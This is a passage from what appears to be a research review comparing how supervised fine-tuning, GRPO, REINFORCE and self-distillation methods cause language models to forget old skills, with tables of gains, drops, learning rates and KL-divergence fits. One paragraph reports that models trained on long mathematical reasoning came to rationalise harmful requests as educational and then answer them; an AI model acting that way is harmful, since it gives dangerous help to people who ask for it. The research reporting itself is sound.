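It may also matter which model wrote the wrong answers. Lowering the probability of another model's mistakes does little to correct the trained model's own, and it may change the model in ways unrelated to chemistry. This can't explain everything, because the CapTrack models didn't write fresh answers during training either.

The data and settings also differed. The SimPO training data covered only chemistry, while the CapTrack pairs included a good deal of general-purpose material. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SimPO at the same learning rates as SFT, from $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$, whereas preference tuning commonly uses rates of $10^{-6}$ or less. They also compared models at high accuracy on the new task, while CapTrack did not train its models toward such a target. These differences could well explain the conflict. The obvious test would be to run DPO and SimPO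 on the same pairs, which neither study did. Until someone does, the SimPO result is good evidence that training on wrong answers doesn't protect old skills by itself, but poor evidence about DPO.

### Removing parts of GRPO

Chen and colleagues tested the components of GRPO on a wider range of models. They first removed the KL penalty, which seems the most obvious safeguard. The balance of gain and drop stayed about the same for every combination of model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval. Those models also had GRPO's largest drops with the penalty in place. The penalty may matter mainly when the reward allows damage, as it does when a checker tests only the form of an answer.

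They then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which uses the raw reward instead of an advantage. Their rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so this is much the same test as 1–0 REINFORCE. The figures are in percentage points.

| Starting model (instruction-tuned) | Trained task | REINFORCE gain | GRPO gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 17.8 | 18.4 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
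| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 8.6 | 14.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 7.5 | 60.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 5.7 | 17.0 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 6.4 | 8.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 11.9 | 29.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The average drop was 1.5 points with REINFORCE and 0.5 with GRPO, compared with 25 for SFT on the same six combinations. The advantage therefore can't account for most of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning. But REINFORCE learned less than GRPO every time, in one case far less, which makes some of its low drops less impressive. On IFEval it also forgot more, so the choice of algorithm makes some difference.

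### Fresh answers and old ones

In several of Chen and colleagues' runs, models forgot heavily after Self-SFT, which trains a model on correct answers that it wrote before training began. The researchers next tried Iterative-SFT, in which the model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data. They used the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as the trained tasks, and trained until accuracy on the trained task matched that of ordinary SFT. The models showed little or no forgetting relative to GRPO, even though they trained for more passes than the SFT models.

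Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT both train the model on text in its own style, without an advantage or a KL penalty. They differ mainly in how old the answers are. This probably matters partly because Self-SFT has at most five answers per question and goes over them twice, so the model can start to memorise their exact wording, which new answers would prevent. Chen and colleagues did not try Iterative-SFT on Llama, which had lost more than Qwen under SFT.

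The answers may not have to come from the model being trained. Chen and colleagues collected the answers that a model generated during a GRPO run and used them for SFT. The resulting model gained slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more. Shenfeld and colleagues got a similar result with answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Such data are strictly speaking off-policy, so it seems to be enough that the answers stay close to what the model would generate anyway. On-policy sampling is a convenient way to get such answers, but perhaps not the only one.

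### Selective updates as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute the difference to which questions cause an update. GRPO skips any question on which all the model's answers earn the same reward, while SFT trains the model toward the example answer even when it has already mastered the question or cannot solve it.

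Their main experiment trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual question-answering datasets in a row. The model finished an average of 10.4 points below its best score on each dataset with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5 per cent to 30.6 with SFT and rose to 48.3 with GRPO. SFT on all seven datasets at once still lowered the score to 33.2, so training in sequence was not the main cause of the drop. The text-only, instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern when trained on school mathematics and medical exam questions one after the other, losing 9 to 10 points with SFT and 1 to 2 with GRPO.

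The training settings probably exaggerate the gap in forgetting between SFT and GRPO. SFT used a learning rate ten times GRPO's and a batch size of 24, compared with 512 for GRPO. SFT also learned more on one medical image dataset, finishing at 62.2 per cent compared with 41.3 per cent for GRPO.

Lai and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from GRPO. Average accuracy on the seven datasets hardly changed, at 59.5 per cent against 60.0, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, the score fell from 86.6 to 74.2 per cent when the prompt asked for reasoning first, but rose from 82.2 to 87.6 with a direct prompt. The loss seems to depend on the prompt format, but a user who asks for reasoning would still notice it.

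The evidence for selective updates is thinner than the evidence that GRPO causes less forgetting. Lai and colleagues sorted the training questions by whether the starting model could solve them at least once in several tries. Training on the solvable questions was stable, while training only on the unsolved ones helped at first and then lowered accuracy. However, this result concerns learning the new task, not forgetting. When they removed the unsolved questions before training, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those questions contributed only noise, forgetting should have stayed the same or fallen.

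Their reward also makes the updates less selective than the explanation suggests, because a tenth of it is for correct formatting. A question that the model cannot solve can therefore still cause a full-sized update. If all eight answers to a question are wrong but seven have the right format, those seven get a reward of 0.1 and the eighth gets 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.38 for each of the seven and −2.65 for the eighth.

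Chen and colleagues replied to the 2025 version of this work, which they read as crediting a particular way of estimating the advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues also replied, but read it as crediting learning from wrong answers. The REINFORCE results count against both explanations. They are less decisive against selective updates, the explanation Lai and colleagues put forward in a version from June 2026, because REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 also skips questions that the model always gets wrong. But Self-SFT skips those questions too and still forgot heavily, so skipping them can't be enough to prevent forgetting.

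Questions that the model always gets right are more interesting. REINFORCE raises the probability of every answer it samples to such a question, but on average these updates cancel:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

When a model trains on its own answers, the updates cancel out on average if all the answers are rewarded equally, but this balance is lost when the answers come from another source. On-policy data therefore provide much of the selectivity that Lai and colleagues describe, and the two explanations are closer than they appear in the dispute.

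### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and for many tasks a developer has only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed a method that learns from examples but still trains on the model's own answers. They call it self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The same model serves as student and teacher:

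1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question and an example answer, along with a request to respond in its own way. It then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

If $c$ is the example answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SDFT}}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

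which is KL(student ‖ teacher). In practice, KL(teacher ‖ student) at each token worked better, still on answers from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training without changing abruptly.

The method depends on a teacher that is good at the task but still close to the starting model. On ToolAlpaca, the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42 per cent of the problems without the example and all of them with it. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

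Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained this model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions. SDFT reached higher accuracy than SFT on the new tasks and was the only method tested without a significant loss on the six tests of old skills. A single model trained with SDFT on all three tasks in a row kept its skill at the earlier ones, whereas SFT lost it as soon as training moved to the next task. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SFT, because Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler settings remove much of SFT's forgetting.

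A separate experiment shows that SDFT can preserve behaviour missing from the training examples. Olmo-3-7B-Think reasons at length before it answers, but the medical training examples contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its replies from an average of 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its medical accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent. SDFT shortened them only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent.

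To check whether the teacher alone explained these results, they also trained students on answers the same teacher had written in advance. These students beat ordinary SFT but not SDFT. The comparison measured only performance on the tool-use task, so it shows that answers generated during training help a model learn but doesn't show whether they prevent forgetting.

On chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3B model, which was too weak a teacher, but it did 4 points better at 7B and 7 points better at 14B. The student also picks up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text..." when the student has no text. Models trained with SDFT still lost some old skills.

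### When on-policy training forgets

*iSDFT* (2026) identifies a weakness in SDFT's loss. At each token, the loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, so the method favours learning over retention. The SDFT experiments included no GRPO runs, so they couldn't show how much this matters compared with reinforcement learning.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared GRPO with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a close relative of SDFT. SDPO's teacher is given a correct solution or feedback on the student's answer. They used instruct and thinking versions of Qwen 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B, and their most detailed results evidently come from a thinking model. They trained that model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

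SDPO learned faster than GRPO. With a frozen teacher, it raised the AIME mathematics score from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent in the first stage, while GRPO raised it to 44.7. In the second stage, SDPO scored 65.7 per cent on science and GRPO 56.4. But by the end of the coding stage, SDPO's AIME score had fallen to 34.4 per cent, and its tool-use score was 9.9 per cent, down from 48.9 before any training. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. An SDPO variant whose teacher's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student's at every step collapsed to scores near zero after the third stage.

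Wang and colleagues attribute this to what the model learns from its answers. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, and the starting model uses each half the time. Rewarding correct answers does not favour either method on average. But if the teacher is given a solution that uses the first method, it might assign that method a probability of 95 per cent, and SDPO trains the student to do the same. KL(starting ‖ trained) is then 0.83, with no gain in accuracy. The teacher can pass on preferences for wording and layout in the same way, at every token.

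The moving teacher adds another risk, because it picks up the student's errors and returns them as training targets. In a run on mathematics alone, the variant with the 5 per cent update averaged 65.3 per cent over five tests, below the starting model's 67.4. When Wang and colleagues instead updated the teacher only once every ten steps, by a similar total amount, the average rose to 71.8 per cent.

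SDPO raised some scores and lowered others. After mathematics training with a frozen teacher, the model lost 7 points on ZebraLogic with SDPO and less than 1 with GRPO. After science training with SDPO, it gained 8 points on the same test, more than with GRPO. SDPO training on coding alone raised the AIME score by 17 points. A thinking model can also raise its AIME score by learning to finish its reasoning within a length limit, so some of these changes may have little to do with learning or forgetting mathematics.

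Self-distillation can also cause losses within the trained subject. In *Mitigating Capability Degradation in LLM Self-Improvement via Representation Geometry Regularization*, Tian and Long (2026) found that models trained by several kinds of on-policy self-distillation began to fail some reasoning questions they had answered correctly earlier in training, even as their overall scores rose. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since a model that samples its answers will sometimes miss a question it usually gets right.

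The results of Wang and colleagues are compatible with those of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, because self-distillation could cause less forgetting than SFT but more than GRPO. However, the comparison with GRPO was uneven. In the settings Wang and colleagues list for the Qwen thinking model, SDPO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 32 questions per step, while GRPO used $10^{-6}$ and 8 questions, for the same number of steps. A model trained at ten times the learning rate would probably change more under almost any objective. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can train on its own fresh answers and still forget badly, but it doesn't establish how much of the forgetting came from the teacher and how much from the learning rate.

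## Experiments that change the settings and data of supervised fine-tuning

In the direct comparisons, the SFT runs that caused heavy forgetting used particular learning rates, batch sizes and example answers. If other choices teach the new task about as well with far less forgetting, then much of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning comes from these choices rather than from SFT itself. Two groups argued along these lines in November 2026. Joshi and colleagues changed the settings, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, changed the data.

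### Nearly the same gain with far less forgetting

Joshi and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on tool use for two passes over the data. One run used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and updated the weights after every 64 examples. The other used a rate of $10^{-5}$ and updated them after every 16. Scores are in per cent:

| Model | Tool use | IFEval | HumanEval | MMLU | Average of six old tests |
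|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (instruction-tuned) | 41.2 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| SFT, higher rate and larger batches | 67.4 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 | 54.3 |
| SFT, lower rate and smaller batches | 66.3 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 | 63.5 |

The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one problem on the 97-problem test, but kept 9.27 points more of the old skills. A developer who chose the other run for its higher tool-use accuracy would lose 30 points on IFEval.

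To avoid such choices, Joshi and colleagues pick settings by a joint criterion, which adds the gain on the new task to the change in the average score on old tasks. With gain and drop defined as before,

$$U = \text{gain} - \text{drop}$$

On chemistry questions, the SFT settings with the best chemistry score gained 36.8 points and lost 8.5, for a $U$ of 28.3. The settings with the best joint score gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, for a $U$ of 33.2. Joshi and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and reported results on another, except for tool use, where the test was too small to split.

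The criterion gives a point on the new task the same weight as a point on the average of the nine old tasks, so a 9-point loss on one old task counts as only 1 point. The chemistry model's IFEval score, for example, fell from 73.3 to 64.2 per cent, but a rise in its coding score from 60.1 to 65.9 offset much of that loss in the average. A developer who cares about instruction following would need a different weighting, or a limit on how much each task's score can fall.

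### The rerun against GRPO

Joshi and colleagues also revisited the Llama experiments of Chen and colleagues. They trained the models with SFT at the original settings, with SFT at gentler settings, and with GRPO. All figures are averages of three runs, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Starting model (instruction-tuned) | Trained task | Original SFT: gain / drop | Gentler SFT: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
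|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Changing the settings cut the average drop from supervised fine-tuning from 26 points to 2, compared with 1 for GRPO. The average gain was between 15 and 16 points in all three columns. In these four cases, the settings account for nearly all of the gap in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. On MMLU, the gentler runs learned more than the original ones, so the original settings caused more forgetting without improving learning.

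GRPO still did slightly better than gentler SFT. On the 1B model, GRPO lost almost nothing, while gentler SFT lost 3 to 4 points. On the 8B model, GRPO gained more on IFEval for a similar loss. Joshi and colleagues adjusted only the SFT settings, so GRPO might have done even better if they had adjusted its settings too.

The original comparison used very different learning rates for GRPO and SFT. In this rerun, GRPO ran at $5\times10^{-6}$, while SFT ran at ten times that rate on the 8B model and twenty times on the 1B model. The rerun's SFT drops on the 8B model, 33.0 and 25.9 points, are close to the published 38.5 and 27.8, so the published figures probably came from the high rate in Chen and colleagues' script rather than the lower one in their appendix.

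### Why a lower rate failed for Chen and colleagues

When Chen and colleagues trained models with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the models forgot less but learned the new task less well, even with more passes over the data.

Both results can be right because the experiments differed. Chen and colleagues ran this test with Self-SFT, which trains the model on its own earlier answers. Those answers contain less that is new to the model than a 70B model's answers do, so it has less to gain from them at any learning rate. Chen and colleagues also compared only two learning rates, and the best one may lie between them. Joshi and colleagues settled on $2\times10^{-5}$ for the 1B model.

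The other difference is the batch size. For a fixed number of passes, smaller batches mean more updates. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough idea of how far training can move a model:

| Change from the original settings | Rate | Updates | Rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: ten passes instead of two | × 0.1 | × 5 | × 0.5 |
| Joshi and colleagues: both MMLU runs | × 0.2 | × 8 | × 1.6 |
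| Joshi and colleagues: IFEval, 8B model | × 0.1 | × 4 | × 0.4 |

By this measure, Chen and colleagues' long run had half the original amount of training, while the gentler MMLU runs had more than the original. The third row also fits, since that run gained 4 points less than the original on IFEval. The measure is crude because updates from small batches are noisier and partly cancel out. Still, it suggests that a lower learning rate works if the model also gets enough updates, and that many small steps do less damage than a few large ones. Joshi and colleagues don't try to explain why.

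### Several tasks in a row, and a larger model

Training a model on several tasks in sequence gives it more chances to forget. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry and then on tool use at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, it scored 64.3 per cent on tool use but lost much of its chemistry skill. They then changed only the tool-use stage, using a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16. The model learned both tasks and kept its chemistry and general skills about as well as with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In another run, they added a third stage of American bar exam questions, and the model again avoided severe forgetting.

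They also repeated the single-task experiments on the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B. These are the SFT results at the settings with the best joint score, in percentage points:

| Trained task | 7B gain | 7B drop | 14B gain | 14B drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 5.3 |

The larger model also forgot badly at high learning rates. Careful tuning made SFT safe on some tasks, but not on the bar exam. Even with the best settings the search found, the 7B model's MATH score fell from 72.3 to 52.9 per cent and its IFEval score from 73.3 to 50.4. When Joshi and colleagues limited the average drop to 2 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points on the bar exam. SDFT learned more than SFT on this task and kept more of the old skills, at both model sizes.

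Tuning for retention also takes more work, because the old skills have to be tested at every setting. Joshi and colleagues found two ways to reduce this work on the 7B model. Testing only MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest led to the same choices as testing all nine skills, and a simple search tried four SFT settings per task instead of 21. The search found the best settings for chemistry and tool use and came within 2.7 points of the best joint score on the bar exam. Neither method protects an untested skill that doesn't decline along with the tested ones.

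### Learning rate against on-policy data

Most of the evidence for on-policy data comes from comparisons that change several things at once. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) used distillation, which trains a small student model to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. They varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers on which they compared the two models' probabilities. The students were Llama 3.2 1B models, the teachers were Llama 3.1 8B models trained for the task, and every run lasted 150 updates.

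Regardless of who wrote the training answers, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at $5\times10^{-5}$. In a finer test on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's answers forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison at equal rates. The lower rate did not necessarily reduce learning. When the loss was KL(teacher ‖ student) at each token, accuracy on the new tasks stayed between 71 and 73 per cent at both rates.

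This is strong evidence that training on fresh answers does not protect a model by itself. It also makes it more likely that the learning rate caused much of the forgetting that Wang and colleagues saw in self-distillation, where SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. But distillation is a mild form of off-policy training. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all reasonable next tokens, whereas SFT trains it only on the token in the example. Teacher and student also come from the same model family, so the teacher's answers may have been fairly familiar to the student. The experiment also included no reinforcement learning.

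### When gentle training is too little

Lowering the learning rate does not always help, at least when models are trained on long reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved at mathematics but got worse on IFEval and AlpacaEval, much as Huan and colleagues had found. A lower learning rate weakened transfer to other tasks further.

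With more passes over the data, many of the scores recovered. After eight passes, the model scored 68.9 per cent on IFEval, compared with 64.2 before training, and its score on the LiveCodeBench coding test rose from 37.5 to 55.1. Replies grew very long early in training, then became shorter as the scores improved. A study that stops after one pass may therefore measure the model when its scores are lowest. But too much training, with 16 passes at double the usual learning rate and no reduction of the rate over time, lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics.

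The quality of the solutions also mattered. After training on solutions from NuminaMath, a lower-quality public collection, the same model's LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.4 per cent and its IFEval score to 52.8. Safety declined even with good solutions. In their reasoning, the trained models would justify answering harmful requests, for example by concluding that the purpose was educational, and then answer them.

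These models had not been through instruction tuning, so the recovery may partly come from the base models learning how to answer. Joshi and colleagues saw no comparable benefit when they trained an instruction-tuned model for a third pass over the chemistry data at a low learning rate, but three passes over shorter answers is a much weaker test.

### The missing comparison with reinforcement learning

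Nobody has yet tuned SFT and RLVR with equal effort on the same instruction-tuned models, chosen the settings by the same criterion, and compared the two methods on questions that weren't used to choose those settings. Joshi and colleagues put most of their tuning effort into SFT and SDFT, and they leave reinforcement learning with a verifier and DPO as open questions.

The closest study to such a comparison counts against Joshi and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues tried dozens of SFT settings on a 3B model, with learning rates as low as $10^{-5}$, and reinforcement learning still preserved more of the old skills when accuracy on the new task was high. The smaller model may explain part of the disagreement. The task may also matter, because SFT did worst on mathematics with long solutions from DeepSeek R1, and Joshi and colleagues didn't train on similar data. Rerunning the 3B experiments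 with both groups' settings would help resolve the disagreement.

Reinforcement learning might need less care than SFT, even if careful SFT can match it. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* found that high learning rates helped SFT on the trained image sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but caused severe forgetting elsewhere, while GRPO's losses were small throughout. *OPDArena* (2026) also found the usual ranking after training on mathematics, with strong retention under RLVR and the largest average loss under SFT.

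However, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are old and widely used, so a recent model probably needs to change little to classify their pictures. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tested vision-language models on recent tasks, chosen because they were unfamiliar to the models and required more learning. Training on these tasks one after another with reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent it and made the new tasks harder to learn. Reinforcement learning may therefore appear to cause little forgetting partly because the tasks used to test it were easy.

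### Giving supervised fine-tuning as much data as reinforcement learning

Hou and colleagues point out that most comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning use the same questions for both methods but not the same answers. In their GRPO runs, the model wrote eight answers to each of about 17,000 mathematics questions, while ordinary SFT would use one answer per question. They started from the base models Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged the results over twelve tests outside mathematics, including science, planning and common sense.

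The first experiment varied the source of the answers used for SFT, with one correct answer per question. On Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8, while SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, raised it to only 34.9. SFT on answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning reached 38.7, and a mixture of 70 per cent answers from that model and 30 per cent from Qwen3-14B reached 40.1.

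They then increased the amount of data in three steps:

- One correct answer for each question that the model solved at least once during reinforcement learning came to about 10,000 examples.
- As many correct answers per question as reinforcement learning had produced came to about 39,600.
- As many answers in total, right or wrong, came to about 138,000.

The smallest set did slightly better outside mathematics than the original one of about 15,000, perhaps because it left out questions that were too hard. Matching the correct answers brought SFT close to reinforcement learning, and matching the total gave these averages:

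| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 43.7 | 42.1 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| SFT, half from each | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 39.7 |

The best SFT mixtures scored 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning on one model and 0.1 points higher on the other. The sampling error on each Qwen 2.5 average is about 0.4, and Hou and colleagues trained each model once, so the results are best read as SFT matching reinforcement learning. Training on more distinct answers worked better than making more passes over fewer answers, with about the same amount of computation. Hou and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains more of the rare solution methods, which help on other subjects.

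The benefit from wrong answers is surprising, because SFT trains the model to imitate every example and about 98,000 of the 138,000 ended in a wrong result. Two language models graded a sample of these and rated most as having largely sound steps. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

These results don't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because the best SFT data came mostly from a model that had already been trained with it. SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B alone still finished 7 points behind on Qwen 2.5. This fits the earlier finding that SFT on answers from a reinforcement learning run causes little forgetting, and again suggests that the source of the answers is important.

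The experiments also provide little evidence about forgetting in an instruction-tuned model. The starting models were pretrained base models, most of the averages rose, and the twelve tests do not cover refusals, conversation, or strict instruction following.

### How answer format distorts the scores

The results on MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tests, are strange. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 9.2 per cent before training, 45.7 after reinforcement learning and 1.1 after SFT on one answer per question from Qwen3-14B. The test offers up to ten options, so a model that guessed would get about 10 per cent. If the SFT model's readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, the grading program could read no more than about 11 per cent of the model's answers.

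The model had probably learned to end its answers in a format the testing program did not recognise. During reinforcement learning, it was asked to put its final answer in a box, as is usual in mathematics, while the tests used the standard prompts of a public testing package. Its score on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the test, fell from 21.0 per cent to 0.8. But its score on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, went from 77.1 per cent to 77.5. Testing software usually scores PIQA by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two options, so the model does not have to write out an answer.

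These two tests have a large effect on the averages for training with one answer per question:

| Training of Qwen 2.5 7B | All twelve tests | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained base model) | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% from the RL-trained model, 30% from Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
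| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |

The two tests account for about 70 per cent of the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. Without them, the 70/30 mixture with only one answer per question nearly matches reinforcement learning. Some of the benefit that Hou and colleagues attribute to more data may therefore come from models returning to a readable answer format. Reinforcement learning's gain is inflated too, because the base model's score of 9.2 per cent was also no better than guessing.

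Joshi and colleagues found a related pattern in instruction-tuned models. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests that require a written reply fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed options fell by 3 to 8. In the harsher tool-use run, the MMLU score fell by 1 point and the IFEval score by 33. The models evidently kept most of the knowledge that MMLU tests but became much worse at producing the reply a task called for.

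Even the 19-point fall in MATH after bar exam training could be partly due to answer format, because the bar exam grader extracts answers from between tags, while the MATH grader extracts them from a box. Regrading the same MATH replies with a program that accepts either format would show how much mathematical ability the model had lost.

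## Measurements that predict forgetting

Testing every old skill during training is slow, so it would help to have one number that rises as a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues propose the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained model, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

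"RL's Razor" reports an "empirical forgetting law" in which a model forgets more the further it diverges from the original model, whichever method trained it. The paper measures this as KL divergence on prompts from the new task, so it needs no prompts from the old tasks. Other groups have since found a much weaker link between divergence and forgetting.

### The image-classification experiment

Training a language model hundreds of times is expensive, so Shenfeld and colleagues did most of this work on a tiny image classifier. Its new task was to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, just as a language model can often answer a question correctly in many ways. The old task was to recognise items of clothing. The researchers first trained the classifier on 500 digit images and 500 clothing images,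 then on digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained networks to label digits by parity, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. One version of SFT used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, while another chose between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label with the right parity. Each method produced about 500 networks, from 15 learning rates and checkpoints saved during training. When the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the starting and trained networks, KL(starting ‖ trained), the networks from all the methods fell along a single curve.

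They then tried other measurements. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for:

| Measurement | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(starting ‖ trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ starting) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
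| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |

Changes in the network's outputs mostly predicted forgetting better than changes inside the network did. The two directions of KL divergence predicted it about equally well, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one. This helps connect the forgetting law to the theorem that reinforcement learning finds nearby solutions, because, as Wang and colleagues note, the theorem is naturally stated for KL(trained ‖ starting), while the law uses KL(starting ‖ trained).

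### Training on ideal labels

If divergence determines how much a model forgets, SFT should cause very little forgetting when its labels keep the divergence as small as possible. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate such labels exactly. These labels are always correct and preserve the starting network's relative probabilities among the correct answers.

Suppose the starting network sees an even digit and gives each of the five even labels 18 per cent and the odd labels 10 per cent in total. The ideal distribution gives each even label 20 per cent. KL(trained ‖ starting) is then 0.11, compared with 1.02 for a network that splits its answers between 0 and 4, and 1.71 for one that always answers 0. All three have perfect accuracy. (The example uses this direction because KL(starting ‖ trained) is infinite once any label's probability reaches zero.)

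SFT on labels drawn from the ideal distribution gave the best trade-off, better than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning has no unique protection against forgetting, at least in this setting.

The result is weaker evidence that KL divergence itself is the cause. The network was first trained on labels drawn at random from all those with the correct parity. The ideal labels were therefore nearly the same as the ones it had already seen, and learning them would require little change of any kind. The run can't separate KL divergence from other measures of closeness.

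### A looser fit in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues got an $R^2$ of 0.71 with the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship still. They estimated KL(starting ‖ trained) from 100 evaluation examples per run. The table sets it beside the drops already given for their two smaller models:

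| Starting model (instruction-tuned) | Trained task | Self-SFT: KL / drop | SFT: KL / drop | GRPO: KL / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
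| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
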